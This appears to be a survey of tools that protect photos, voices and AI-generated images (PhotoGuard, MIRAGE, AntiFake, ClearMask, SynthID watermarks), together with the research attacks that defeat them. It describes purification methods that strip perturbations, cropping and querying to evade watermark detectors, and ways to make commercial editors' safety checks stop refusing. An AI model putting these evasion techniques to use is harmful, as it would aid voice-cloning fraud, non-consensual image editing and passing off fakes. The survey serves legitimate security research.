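Later tests suggest that compression weakens PhotoGuard without always defeating it. *PREEMPT* (October 2026), a set of tests, found that the routine processing photos undergo when people share them was generally not enough to defeat protections. Tool makers have also adapted to compression. *DCT-Shield* (2025) computes its perturbation in the frequency components that JPEG uses, so more of it survives. But according to *DiE-VL* (November 2026), existing protections still fail when the same photo has to withstand both a change of editor and ordinary processing.

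### When the adversary uses a different editor

Researchers call it model mismatch when the adversary's editor differs from PhotoGuard's surrogate, the model it was designed to disrupt. Mismatch is a bigger problem for protection against photo editing than against face recognition, because an editor that the perturbation doesn't disrupt also redraws the photo. The new copy contains little or none of the perturbation, so the adversary can edit it in any program, including the surrogate.

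*Purify Once, Edit Freely*, from March 2026, tested PhotoGuard's encoder method, Mist and four other research methods on 2,100 edits of portraits, objects and animals. All the protections were computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5, but editing the photos with Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead barely helped the adversary. PhotoGuard disrupted edits about equally well in both versions, with a PSNR of 14.7 dB in the older one and 14.2 dB in the newer one.

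They then cleaned the photos with a purifier based on FLUX, an image model with a different design. They had adapted it in about four hours on one consumer graphics card, using public pictures with added noise and no protected photos. The table shows the results for edits in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A higher PSNR means the edit was closer to an edit of the same photo without protection, so the protection was weaker. The second column uses LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that Glaze also uses.

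| Protection | Visible change to the photo (LPIPS) | PSNR, no processing | PSNR after JPEG compression | PSNR after the FLUX purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.462 | 14.7 dB | 16.4 dB | 17.5 dB |
| Mist | 0.460 | 14.6 dB | 16.3 dB | 17.9 dB |
| AdvDM | 0.458 | 15.7 dB | 16.3 dB | 18.5 dB |
| SDS | 0.393 | 16.0 dB | 17.0 dB | 19.1 dB |
| AdvPaint | 0.338 | 13.8 dB | 16.9 dB | 19.4 dB |
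| DiffusionGuard | 0.258 | 15.2 dB | 18.4 dB | 19.3 dB |
| None | 0 | n/a | 22.2 dB | 19.6 dB |

The purifier slightly changes every picture, so an adversary could expect at best about 19.6 dB, the result for unprotected photos. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard lost almost all their effect. PhotoGuard and Mist held up best, but they also altered the photos most, and few people would want to post a portrait with changes as visible as PhotoGuard's. Nightshade, by comparison, caps LPIPS at 0.07, although the figures may not be exactly comparable because researchers use several versions of the measure.

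The remaining protection seems to have depended on this distortion. When the researchers halved the limit on pixel changes, the purifier brought photos protected by any of the six methods to within 0.2 dB of the result for unprotected photos. Stronger purification also worked better on the heavily altered photos, raising the results for PhotoGuard and Mist to 18.3 dB.

The researchers adapted PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist to compute perturbations against Step1X-Edit, a newer editing model with a design similar to that of FLUX. These perturbations disrupted Step1X-Edit, but the FLUX purifier still removed much of their effect.

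### Commercial editors

Someone with a commercial editor may not need to remove a photo's protection before editing it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, five other editing systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, edited protected photos about as well as unprotected ones. The evidence was a few sample pictures, such as one of a kitten that each editor moved indoors.

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard on 148 pictures, including 48 of people. They computed its perturbations against a recent open version of FLUX, submitted the protected pictures to three commercial editors in June 2026, and asked an AI model to judge the results. PhotoGuard's whole-process method stopped 7.4% of edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 10.8% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and 2.0% by xAI's Grok Imagine. These figures may overstate the protection, because editors also make mistakes with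 unprotected pictures.

### From specialised attacks to ordinary image models

For a time, removing a perturbation well seemed to require a purpose-built method, such as IMPRESS, the 2023 attack on Glaze, or INSIGHT, which An and colleagues presented in August 2024. INSIGHT builds on the observation that the perturbation misleads the model but not people, and that a camera captures a picture much as people see it. The adversary photographs the protected picture, and INSIGHT computes a second perturbation that makes the model's features for the protected picture match its features for the photo.

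An and colleagues tested INSIGHT on ten protections, including both PhotoGuard methods, and on three kinds of misuse, including editing a single photo. Participants in their study preferred INSIGHT's results to those of the best earlier method in 93.9% of cases on average.

By February 2026, general-purpose image models could also remove protective perturbations. Pleimling and colleagues tested this in eight case studies covering six protections. They gave the models protected pictures with a short request to remove noise, without adapting the models to any of the protections. PhotoGuard was not among the six, but the studies covered several different uses of perturbations.

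UnGANable was the tool closest to photo editing. It protects photos of faces from an older kind of face editor, which converts a face into a code, changes the code and rebuilds the face. UnGANable disrupts the first step, so the rebuilt face belongs to somebody else. Among photos that UnGANable had protected successfully, the editor rebuilt a recognisable face from 77.8% after cleaning by Stable Diffusion 3. The figure was 63.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, and the same with simple smoothing. UnGANable was therefore already weak, but the difference between the two models also shows that adversaries benefit when ordinary image models improve.

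The researchers compared FLUX directly with INSIGHT on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the paintings before and after cleaning, then had an automated classifier guess the style of the new images. Van Gogh was among its top three guesses for 1.3% of images without cleaning, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX. However, even after FLUX, Van Gogh was the first guess for only 4.1% of images. The collection was also small, because INSIGHT's developers could not supply a larger one. The result is good evidence that a general model can match a specialised attack, but weaker evidence that the new images copied the style well.

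*Purify Once, Edit Freely* found a similar contrast with photos. IMPRESS took about 12 minutes per picture and left PhotoGuard's protection slightly stronger, with a PSNR of 14.3 dB, while the FLUX purifier took about a minute. The FLUX purifier was not quite an ordinary model because it had some extra training, but Pleimling and colleagues show that an adversary can often do without that training.

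VINE, an invisible watermark, held up best of the protections in the study. The detector still found the watermark in 87.8% of pictures after FLUX had processed them. VINE puts its signal in broad, gradual changes of brightness and colour, which image models tend to preserve. But much of the signal was near the edges of the pictures, and trimming a thin strip from each one cut detection to 6.6%.

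Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that took their attack into account. They added an image model's cleaning step to UnGANable's search for a perturbation, hoping to find one that would survive cleaning. In a test on 17 photos, the adversary still recovered the face in 83% of cases. They tried only two protections this way, so a better design may exist.

### Making the editor refuse

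MIRAGE, built by Nasery and colleagues, is instead meant to make commercial editors refuse any request to change a photo. These editors check uploaded pictures for forbidden content before editing them, so MIRAGE uses eight surrogate models to find a perturbation that moves the photo's features towards those of sexually explicit pictures. In the June 2026 test, GPT-Image refused to edit any of the protected pictures, while Grok refused 94.0% of them and Gemini 88.5%.

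These refusals largely survived compression, screenshots and most other simple processing. Cleaning the pictures with an ordinary image model left refusal rates between 56% and 78%. An adaptive attack that used public models to move the features back was more effective, and the three editors then refused only 6–11% of the pictures. An adversary can also run an open editor on their own computer, which may have no such check.

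MIRAGE could therefore stop casual misuse of the best-known services, at least for a while. In its makers' tests, its success against Grok changed considerably within June 2026, possibly because xAI had updated its checks without announcing it. Protecting one picture takes 15 minutes on a professional graphics card. MIRAGE might also cause a social network's filters to classify a family photo as explicit and block it, though the researchers did not test this.

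### Did these tools reach the public?

PhotoGuard never became a consumer product on the scale of Fawkes or Glaze. The MIT team published its code and an online demonstration, and VentureBeat quoted Salman calling it a proof of concept. He hoped social media companies would apply it to every upload, according to PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI* (2023). No major platform appears to have done so. MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation* said PhotoGuard was "not a panacea" and called on policymakers and developers to act.

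Demand for protection was clear by early 2026. Nasery and colleagues cite a January report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok was flooding the social network X with sexualised images of women and children. They also cite a February Reuters report that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images after xAI introduced new restrictions, even when told the people shown had not consented. In June, a Canadian watchdog said Grok had violated privacy law, and more people were seeking to sue xAI after a British MP's test case.

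There appears to be no public evidence that many people used PhotoGuard or similar tools during this controversy. Those who did would probably have gained little. PhotoGuard stopped only 2% of Grok's edits in the June test, which used ordinary requests such as placing a person in an office. MIRAGE did much better but was not released until that month.

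## AntiFake and similar tools against voice cloning

Cloning a voice, like editing a photo with AI, takes only one sample of the person and doesn't require the adversary to train a model on it. *Hello, It's Me* (2021), an early study of voice-cloning attacks, assumed an adversary with less than five minutes of the target's speech, taken from public clips or recorded in secret. By 2023, a few seconds of speech could be enough.

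Some attackers use cloned voices to deceive people. *VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) describes how criminals cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister and persuaded an entrepreneur to wire nearly €1 million, a scam that Italian authorities uncovered in February 2025. Other attackers want to get past speaker verification, software that some banks use to check a caller's identity by voice. Researchers have tested protection tools much more thoroughly with verification software than with human listeners.

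AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023), from Washington University in St. Louis, is the best-known protection against voice cloning. Users add a perturbation to a recording before posting it, so that any clone made from the recording sounds like someone else.

### From a recording to a clone

A cloning program turns a recording of a person's voice into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It cuts the chart into segments, and a feature extractor called the speaker encoder converts each one into a list of numbers that represents the voice. The program combines these lists into a speaker embedding, a list of fixed length that represents how the person sounds, whatever they are saying. Developers train the encoder to place embeddings of the same person's voice close together and far from those of other people. A generator then produces new speech from the embedding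 and a written text. A related technique, voice conversion, takes the words from a recording of someone else speaking instead of from a text.

Speaker verification relies on embeddings too. The software stores an embedding *c* of the real person, computes an embedding *e* from the new recording, and accepts the speaker if the similarity

*s* = (*e* · *c*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c*‖)

is above a threshold. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the stored voice is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.75. A clone at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and passes, while a clone at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.28 and fails. The protection has to push clones below the threshold, but the adversary only needs to get them back above it, which does not require a perfect copy of the voice.

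### How AntiFake changes the embedding

AntiFake searches for the perturbation *δ* that will

maximise *D*(*g*(*x* + *δ*), *g*(*x*)) − *α* · *M*(*δ*).

Here *x* is the recording, *g* is the speaker encoder, *D* is the distance between two embeddings, *M* measures how audible the change is, and *α* sets how heavily the search penalises audible changes. One version of AntiFake aims for a set distance from the original embedding, and the other moves the embedding towards that of a different real speaker. Neither pushes the embedding as far as possible, because the cloning program might then produce silence or whistling and alert the adversary.

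To help choose that speaker, the user listens to sentences by five strangers and rates how different each sounds from their own voice. The program combines these ratings with its own measurements. Only 13.6% of the resulting clones sounded like the chosen stranger, but the aim was just to make them stop sounding like the user. When the stranger was of the other gender, 82.4% of the clones took on that gender, which would make a fake easier for the user's friends to notice.

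Because the cloning program combines several segments, a few that have barely moved can keep the overall embedding close to the original. AntiFake therefore gives more weight to segments that have moved less. If three segments have moved by distances of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are about 57%, 29% and 14%.

Like LowKey, AntiFake uses four surrogate models at once. Yu and colleagues measured how much this helped against ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service whose encoder they did not know. The table shows the share of ElevenLabs clones that verification software no longer accepted, and the sound quality of the protected recordings as estimated by a program. They tested two of the possible pairs of models and two of the possible sets of three.

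| Surrogate encoders | ElevenLabs clones blocked | Sound quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0–16.8% | 3.74–3.84 |
| Two | 84.8–88.6% | 3.57–3.62 |
| Three | 90.6–92.0% | 3.46–3.50 |
| Four | 97.7% | 3.37 |

A single surrogate gave almost no protection against an unknown system. Each additional one improved transfer but made the recording sound worse.

### What the makers measured in 2023

Yu and colleagues cloned the voices of 100 speakers with ElevenLabs and four open-source programs: SV2TTS, YourTTS, TorToiSe and a voice converter. From 60,000 clones, they selected 600 that passed speaker verification and sounded like the real person to human judges. They then tested whether AntiFake would have prevented these 600. Two open-source verification systems rejected 98.5–99.5% of clones made from protected recordings, and Microsoft Azure's rejected all of them. Listeners rated these clones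 about 4.9 out of 5 for how different they sounded from the real speaker.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the four open-source programs used encoders that overlapped with AntiFake's surrogates. ElevenLabs was therefore the only real test of whether AntiFake's protection transfers to encoders it wasn't designed against.

Yu and colleagues also tried to defeat AntiFake, their own tool. Lowering the recording's precision, lowering its sampling rate and rebuilding it from a spectrogram had little effect on the protection. Filtering out some frequencies weakened it most, but the clones then sounded blurred and none passed verification. In another test, an adversary repeatedly adjusted 100 protected recordings and checked the results against a verification system. Three clones passed, each after roughly 8,000 to 9,000 attempts, and only when the system revealed its confidence score. The researchers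 warned that future purification methods might remove the perturbation without any knowledge of the speaker.

The 24 participants in AntiFake's usability study gave it 87.6 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, where 68 is average. They transcribed the protected speech correctly and rated its quality at 3.54 out of 5. Four asked for a simpler, one-click version. Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* noted that a representative study would need more people. The study measured whether people could use the program and understand its output, so it is not evidence that the protection works.

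It is unclear how much AntiFake degrades a recording. Yu and colleagues' automated estimate of quality was 3.32–3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.45 they measured for one collection of unaltered speech. *ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival tool, reports 2.82 from the same estimator. Listeners in that study rated AntiFake recordings 2.41 on a scale from 1 (very noisy) to 5 (no noticeable noise). The ClearMask team had a reason to emphasise this weakness, and their automated measure of intelligibility, 0.34 out of 1, is hard to reconcile with the participants' correct transcriptions. But people can understand speech and still find it too noisy for a podcast or a music video.

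AntiFake took more than three minutes to process one clip on a powerful graphics card, and the test clips averaged about five seconds. The developers' university, WashU, said in 2023 that the tool could protect short clips. One of the developers, Ning Zhang, later entered a related tool, DeFake, in a US Federal Trade Commission contest.

### De-AntiFake

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, ICML conference, July 2025) was the first systematic test of voice protections against purification. It evaluated AntiFake and two research methods, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, against six cloning programs.

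De-AntiFake first tested purifiers that other researchers had built to defend speech-recognition and similar systems from adversarial audio. The most effective one applies DiffPure's method to sound, adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. As with pictures, more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more detail, so different speakers begin to sound alike. This matters little for recognising words, but voice cloning depends on those details.

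De-AntiFake adds a second stage to restore the recordings altered by the first. Fan and colleagues ran ordinary, unprotected recordings through the first stage and trained another model to turn the results back into the originals. The training data included no protected recordings, but the model still works on them because, after the first stage, protected and unprotected recordings are much alike to a cloning program. The model also receives a transcript and the typical spectrogram of each speech sound in it. These are reliable because the perturbation disguises the speaker but leaves the words intact. The adversary therefore needs a transcript, which they can make by listening, but does not need to know which protection the person used.

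The main measure is speaker verification accuracy, the share of clones that a verification system accepts as the real person. A higher figure means worse protection for the user. The table shows the results for one of the two systems in the study.

| Protection | No purification | Best earlier purifier | De-AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
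| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |

One verification system accepted 16.4% of the clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings without purification and 76.2% after De-AntiFake. The other system, which was harder to fool, accepted 15.2% and 66.0%. All the clones in the test had fooled at least one of the systems when the researchers made them from unprotected recordings. The often-quoted rise from 45.1% to 76.2% compares two attacks on AntiFake, so it shows how much De-AntiFake's second stage improved on earlier purifiers.

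The 16.4% figure is an average across cloning programs, and AntiFake's protection transferred poorly to newer ones. Both verification systems accepted fewer than 6% of clones from the four programs whose encoders AntiFake had used as surrogates. They accepted between 33% and 46% of clones from two newer programs, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC, even though nobody had tried to remove the perturbation. An adversary could defeat AntiFake fairly often just by choosing a newer program, much as a newer model had defeated Fawkes.

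Twenty people also compared clones with the real speakers' voices, making 800 judgements in total. They thought the clones sounded more like the real speakers when De-AntiFake had purified the audio than when earlier purifiers or none had been used. Their judgements matter for fraud against relatives and colleagues, because a clone that passes a verification system may not convince a person.

Fan and colleagues then adapted AttackVC to the attack, using full access to the purifier to recompute perturbations that would survive it. The verification system still accepted more than 80% of clones. The test covered only one protection and one cloning program. It also used approximations, because an exact calculation through the purifier would have needed too much memory, so a better-designed perturbation might protect better. A real user, however, would not know which purifier the adversary has.

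### VocalBridge

VocalBridge, a purification model from January 2026, learns from before-and-after pairs, as BridgePure and LightShed do with images. The pairs come from recordings of unrelated people. The model works on a compressed version of the sound, which is easier than working on the raw recording. It learns a path from noisy protected speech to clean speech, whereas an ordinary diffusion purifier learns only what clean speech is like. It does not need a transcript, and one version estimates the timing of speech sounds from the recording itself.

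Abbasihafshejani and colleagues tested it on AntiFake and four other protections, with six cloning programs and three verification systems. They measured a restoration rate:

clones rejected before purification but accepted after it ÷ all clones rejected before purification.

The restoration rate differs from the measure in *De-AntiFake*, which counts every accepted clone. Suppose a protection causes a system to reject 80 of 100 clones, and purification gets 24 of those 80 accepted. The restoration rate is 30%, but the system now accepts up to 44 of the 100, because it accepted the other 20 before purification.

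The better version of VocalBridge had average restoration rates between 28.9% and 45.0%, depending on the protection. Its rate against AntiFake was 31.7%, lower than De-AntiFake's 39.4% in the same test. The De-AntiFake paper describes needing only the transcript, although Abbasihafshejani and colleagues write that the method needs full access to AntiFake.

Results depended heavily on the verification system. When text-to-speech programs cloned AntiFake-protected speech, VocalBridge's restoration rate was 49.0% with one system and 11.8% with another. A bank's system might behave like either one, and it might also check for signs of synthetic speech.

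VocalBridge also works to some extent on protections it has not seen. When the researchers trained a simpler version on only one protection, its average restoration rate stayed about the same for POP, another protection, but fell from 26% to 18% for AntiFake. Attackers can therefore restore more AntiFake-protected audio if they run AntiFake themselves to make training pairs.

The evidence about human listeners is much more limited than in *De-AntiFake*. Twenty-seven people rated the sound quality of clones made after purification, but they were not asked whose voice they heard. About three-quarters of the ratings were average or better. Help Net Security wrote in *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected* that the listening study supported the finding that speech quality remained intact. That is fair, but the study does not show that the clones would fool anyone who knows the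 speaker.

The researchers also recomputed protections with full knowledge of VocalBridge, but in a test with one cloning program, the verification system still accepted more than 75% of clones. They used the same kind of approximation as Fan and colleagues, so the same caution applies.

### Protection without added noise

Wang and colleagues designed ClearMask to avoid the hiss that AntiFake adds to recordings. ClearMask first removes 12 of 1,025 narrow frequency bands, choosing those that most affect the spectrogram a cloning program receives. It then alters the texture of the sound, much as a photo filter changes colours. Finally, it adds an artificial echo lasting at most 30 milliseconds, too short for people to hear as a separate sound. ClearMask optimises the last two changes against several surrogate encoders.

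In the makers' tests, an open-source verification system rejected 99.2% of the clones ElevenLabs made from protected speech and 98.3% of those made by Play.ht, another commercial service. Without protection, it rejected at most 1%. None of the 28 listeners judged any clone of protected speech to be the same person as the original speaker. They rated the protected recordings 4.26 out of 5 for lack of noise, compared with 2.41 for AntiFake. Processing took about a minute per clip.

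Wang and colleagues tested ClearMask, their own tool, against two kinds of adversary. One used the same four simple kinds of processing that AntiFake had withstood. The other knew about the echo and tried to remove it with the same encoders ClearMask uses. Neither recovered a usable voice. Wang and colleagues argue that even full knowledge of ClearMask would not help an adversary, because the other two changes are irreversible.

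That argument is weaker than it sounds. An adversary only needs to fill in plausible frequencies that bring the embedding back above the threshold, not the exact ones that ClearMask removed. Generative models are good at filling such gaps, and the upscaler in the attack on Glaze worked this way. An adversary could also run ClearMask on other people's recordings and train a model on the pairs of original and protected audio, as VocalBridge does. Wang and colleagues considered training a cloning program to resist protected speech but dismissed the idea because it would take more than 20 days, though a company could easily spend that long on it.

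No outside team appears to have published an adaptive attack on ClearMask. The VocalBridge study covered five other protections, so ClearMask's high success rates come only from its makers.

Other developers have focused on speed. *Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) reports protecting a clip in one to four seconds, compared with 38–58 seconds for AntiFake on the same equipment. With one cloning program, a verification system rejected 98.8% of clones, and still rejected more than 91% after each of the four simple kinds of processing. AntiFake passed similar tests in 2023, two years before De-AntiFake, so passing them is little evidence of how the new tool would fare against a purifier built to restore voices.

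### What makes voices harder to protect

Pal, Juvela and colleagues reviewed ten protections in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, a paper for the 2026 Odyssey conference. They found that many protections survive ordinary changes in transmission, such as compression, resampling and background noise, but often don't account for purification by neural networks. Their table of what each protection can withstand includes MP3 compression and several noise-removal programs, but not diffusion-based purification.

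They also point out that some newer cloning systems have no separate speaker embedding to disrupt. In systems built on diffusion models or on language models that generate sound, the speaker's identity is often spread through the whole process of producing speech. Fan and colleagues found a related problem with SeedVC, which uses details of the spectrogram as well as an embedding. AttackVC and VoiceGuard failed against it even when the researchers computed the perturbations with full access to SeedVC.

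Recordings also change more than pictures do before they reach an adversary. A phone, a messaging app and a video platform may each compress the same clip, and a telephone call usually keeps only frequencies below 4 kHz. Someone can also re-record a clip from a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues note that room echoes often ruin adversarial audio aimed at speech recognition because the perturbations are weak. This suggests that re-recording could weaken AntiFake too, though evidence from speech recognition is only indirect.

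An adversary may not need a protected recording, because many people have already posted unprotected videos and others appear in recordings by friends, employers or journalists. A single unprotected copy also weakens protection for faces, but voice cloning needs unusually little material. Wang and colleagues found that ten seconds of clear speech was enough for commercial services. Yu and colleagues advise users to remove their names from public recordings where they can.

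AntiFake also leaves phone calls unprotected, because users cannot process their speech before saying it. An adversary can call a user, keep them talking for a few seconds and record the call. Both the AntiFake and De-AntiFake studies assumed an adversary who could not record the person directly, so AntiFake's makers did not claim to protect against this.

LiveMask, a real-time version of ClearMask, is meant to fill part of this gap. It learns one set of frequencies and one echo from 150 seconds of the user's speech, then applies them to everything the user says, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. In reported tests, a verification system rejected at least 97.4% of clones from the two commercial services. But LiveMask must process the sound between the microphone and the calling app, so it cannot protect someone who answers an ordinary telephone without it or speaks near a stranger's recorder.

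## Invisible watermarks on AI-generated images

Invisible watermarks are meant to help people recognise what AI models produce, whereas the tools described so far are meant to stop the models from misusing real photos, artworks and voices. If a company watermarks every picture its image generator makes, someone who sees a suspicious picture can use the matching detector to check whether that generator made it.

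The best-known system is Google's SynthID, announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later, Google put the total across all media at more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

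Companies turned to watermarks partly because the alternatives are weak. Programs that look for flaws in AI pictures tend to fail on pictures from generators they were not trained on. Companies can also attach a record of a picture's origin to the file as metadata, but software often removes it by accident and anyone can delete it. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive copying.

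Watermarks also differ from the other tools in that the AI company applies the mark, the adversary is usually someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as real, and the person misled is the viewer. Unlike users of Fawkes or Glaze, the company can keep its detector secret, update it at any time and change the mark on future pictures, but it cannot change pictures already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues point out that the detector has to keep recognising every old version of the mark, so an old version's weaknesses can persist for years.

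### How a detector decides

Many watermarks are strings of bits, each either 0 or 1. The detector extracts a string from any picture it receives, marked or not, and counts how many bits match the company's watermark. In an unmarked picture, each bit has roughly a 50% chance of matching. For a watermark of *n* bits, the probability that *k* or more match by luck is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

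where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. The company picks a threshold *k* that makes this probability, the false positive rate, acceptably small. The table shows the choices for an invented watermark of 20 bits.

| Matching bits required | False positive rate | False alarms per million unmarked photos |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.07% | 20,700 |
| 16 | 0.59% | 5,900 |
| 18 | 0.02% | 200 |
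| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Suppose the company requires 16 of the 20 bits to match. A marked picture that still matches in 18 places after compression is detected as watermarked. If an attack leaves only 13 matches, the detector reports no watermark, even though 13 is more than chance would usually produce. An adversary therefore only has to damage five bits, not erase the whole mark. Raising the threshold to 18 would cause far fewer false alarms, but the adversary would then only have to damage three bits.

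Gowal and colleagues note that, in practice, the extracted bits do not behave like fair coin tosses, so they set SynthID's detection thresholds by testing it on large collections of watermarked and unwatermarked images. They compared SynthID with competing methods at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and they describe a way for the detector to give no answer in doubtful cases.

### Marks in the pixels and marks in the structure

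SynthID adds its mark to the finished picture, which lets Google use one system for all its image generators. Google trained two networks together, an encoder *f* that adds the mark and a detector *g* that looks for it. The training minimises the average, over many pictures *x* and many everyday edits *τ*, of

ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

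Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "marked", −1 means "unmarked", and *d* measures how visibly the mark changes the image. Training therefore makes the mark survive typical edits such as cropping, rotation and photo filters, but not necessarily the worst edit an adversary could devise. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

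A semantic watermark changes the structure of the picture, while a non-semantic one changes only fine detail. Tree-Ring, the standard example of a semantic watermark, hides a pattern in the random noise that some image generators start from. A prompt for a dog on a bike then produces a different dog on a bike than it would have without the watermark. To check a picture, the detector works backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern.

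The type of watermark does not depend on when a company adds it. Meta's Stable Signature modifies the image generator, yet it changes only fine detail along edges such as hair and wrinkles. StegaStamp marks a finished picture, but researchers usually group it with the semantic watermarks because it makes gradual changes in texture across the whole image.

### UnMarker

Before 2025, the most practical way to remove a watermark was to add noise to the image and rebuild it with a generative model, much as purifiers do with protective perturbations. This removed non-semantic watermarks but usually left semantic ones intact. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacks both kinds without access to the detector or knowledge of which watermark the company uses.

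Kassis and Hengartner start from the fact that a watermark detector has to check the same features in every picture. Individual pixel values are unsuitable for a mark because they depend on what the picture shows, and cropping can remove them. They conclude that a robust mark has to change how strongly brightness varies at different scales across the whole picture. Non-semantic marks use the finest scales, where sharp edges hide them, and semantic marks use the coarser ones. Their attack, UnMarker, disrupts both within a limit on visible change, and also crops the picture's borders.

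Kassis and Hengartner tested seven watermarks on 100 pictures each, with false positive rates of about 1%, or 2% for Tree-Ring. Without an attack, the detectors found every mark. The table compares UnMarker with the older method of adding noise and rebuilding the image, with and without cropping. LPIPS again measures visible change.

| Watermark | Type | Still detected after noise and rebuilding | Still detected after UnMarker | LPIPS, noise and rebuilding | LPIPS, UnMarker |
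|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Semantic | 95% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Tree-Ring | Semantic | 79% | 40% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Yu1 | Non-semantic | 8% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| PTW | Non-semantic | 16% | 11% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Stable Signature | Non-semantic | 0% | 4% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| HiDDeN | Non-semantic | 0% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Yu2 | Non-semantic | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

UnMarker's main advance was its results against semantic watermarks, since an older method had already defeated the other watermarks. UnMarker also depended on cropping. Without cropping, the detectors still found 98% of Tree-Ring marks and 59% of StegaStamp marks. Cropping alone defeated the Yu2 watermark.

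UnMarker weakened StegaStamp's watermark but did not erase it. On average, 61.5% of the bits still matched, just short of the 63% that the detector required and well above the 50% expected by chance. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these pictures but also flag more genuine photos. Most companies would want a stricter threshold than 63%. With StegaStamp's 100 bits, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires 66 matches, and the detector would then catch fewer than 43% of the attacked pictures. Kassis and Hengartner also tried to recover the watermarks by cleaning the attacked pictures with a diffusion model, but detection fell further, to 15% for StegaStamp and 16% for Tree-Ring.

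The effect on picture quality is less clear. The LPIPS scores, which compare individual pictures, are at or below 0.15, the level at which Kassis and Hengartner expected changes to become visible. A second measure, which compares whole collections of pictures, favoured the older method for both semantic watermarks. Kassis told the Canadian Press that the results are "visually identical" to the marked originals (paNOW, *Canadian researchers create tool to remove anti-deepfake watermarks from AI content*, 2025). *DeMark* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival attack, says that UnMarker causes noticeable quality loss.

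### Is a detector that finds 43% useless?

Kassis and Hengartner consider a watermark useless once its detector finds fewer than half of the attacked images, because flipping a coin would identify half. But flipping a coin would also wrongly flag half of all genuine photos, whereas StegaStamp's detector flags fewer than 1%.

Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 500 are genuine and 500 are fakes that someone has run through UnMarker. A detector with a 43% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 215 fakes and 5 genuine photos. About 98% of the flagged pictures are fake, so a detected watermark is still strong evidence unless someone has forged it. The other 780 pictures include 285 fakes, so the lack of a detected watermark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine, lowering the chance that it is fake from 50% to 37%.

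The adversary can also try again. If each attacked picture has a 57% chance of escaping detection and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will escape about 92% of the time. The adversary still needs to know which one escaped, so it matters who can use the detector.

### SynthID's detector becomes public

The *UnMarker* paper did not test SynthID. Kassis and Hengartner had asked companies for access to their systems and received no answer, so they used open-source watermarks. According to the United Nations University article *Unmarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*, Kassis later told The Register that UnMarker cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to around 21%. The University of Waterloo press release *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says only that the attack worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID.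 No published account of the SynthID test appears to give the number of pictures or the version of the watermark, so the 21% figure is much weaker evidence than the paper's results.

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the UnMarker result. It did deny a separate claim in April 2026, when a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have found a way to remove SynthID marks from images or insert them, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*. Aloshdenny described exposing the mark by averaging many plain black AI-generated images. Gowal and colleagues had already identified simple, predictable images as a risk and suggested that a company could leave nearly uniform ones unmarked.

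Until October 2026, Google let only selected testers and partners use its detection service. On 7 October, Google's Pushmeet Kohli announced a public website for checking pictures (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The website makes the watermark far more useful to viewers, who previously had few ways to check for one, but it also gives attackers feedback. Earlier research had shown that an attacker who can query a detector can keep adjusting a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. The UnMarker paper had ruled out such attacks only because companies kept their detectors private.

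*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries to the detector. This should hinder attacks that need thousands of attempts, but it will do less to stop someone who has made three versions of one fake and wants to check which one evades detection before posting it.

### DeMark and newer watermarks

DeMark, released in January 2026, takes a different approach from UnMarker. The watermarks it targets merge the picture and the mark into a single list of features, then build the marked picture from that list. Song and colleagues trained a network to describe a marked picture with a new list *z* that contains as few non-zero numbers as possible, and to rebuild the picture from it. The training minimises

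visible difference between the two pictures + *α* · ‖*z*‖₁,

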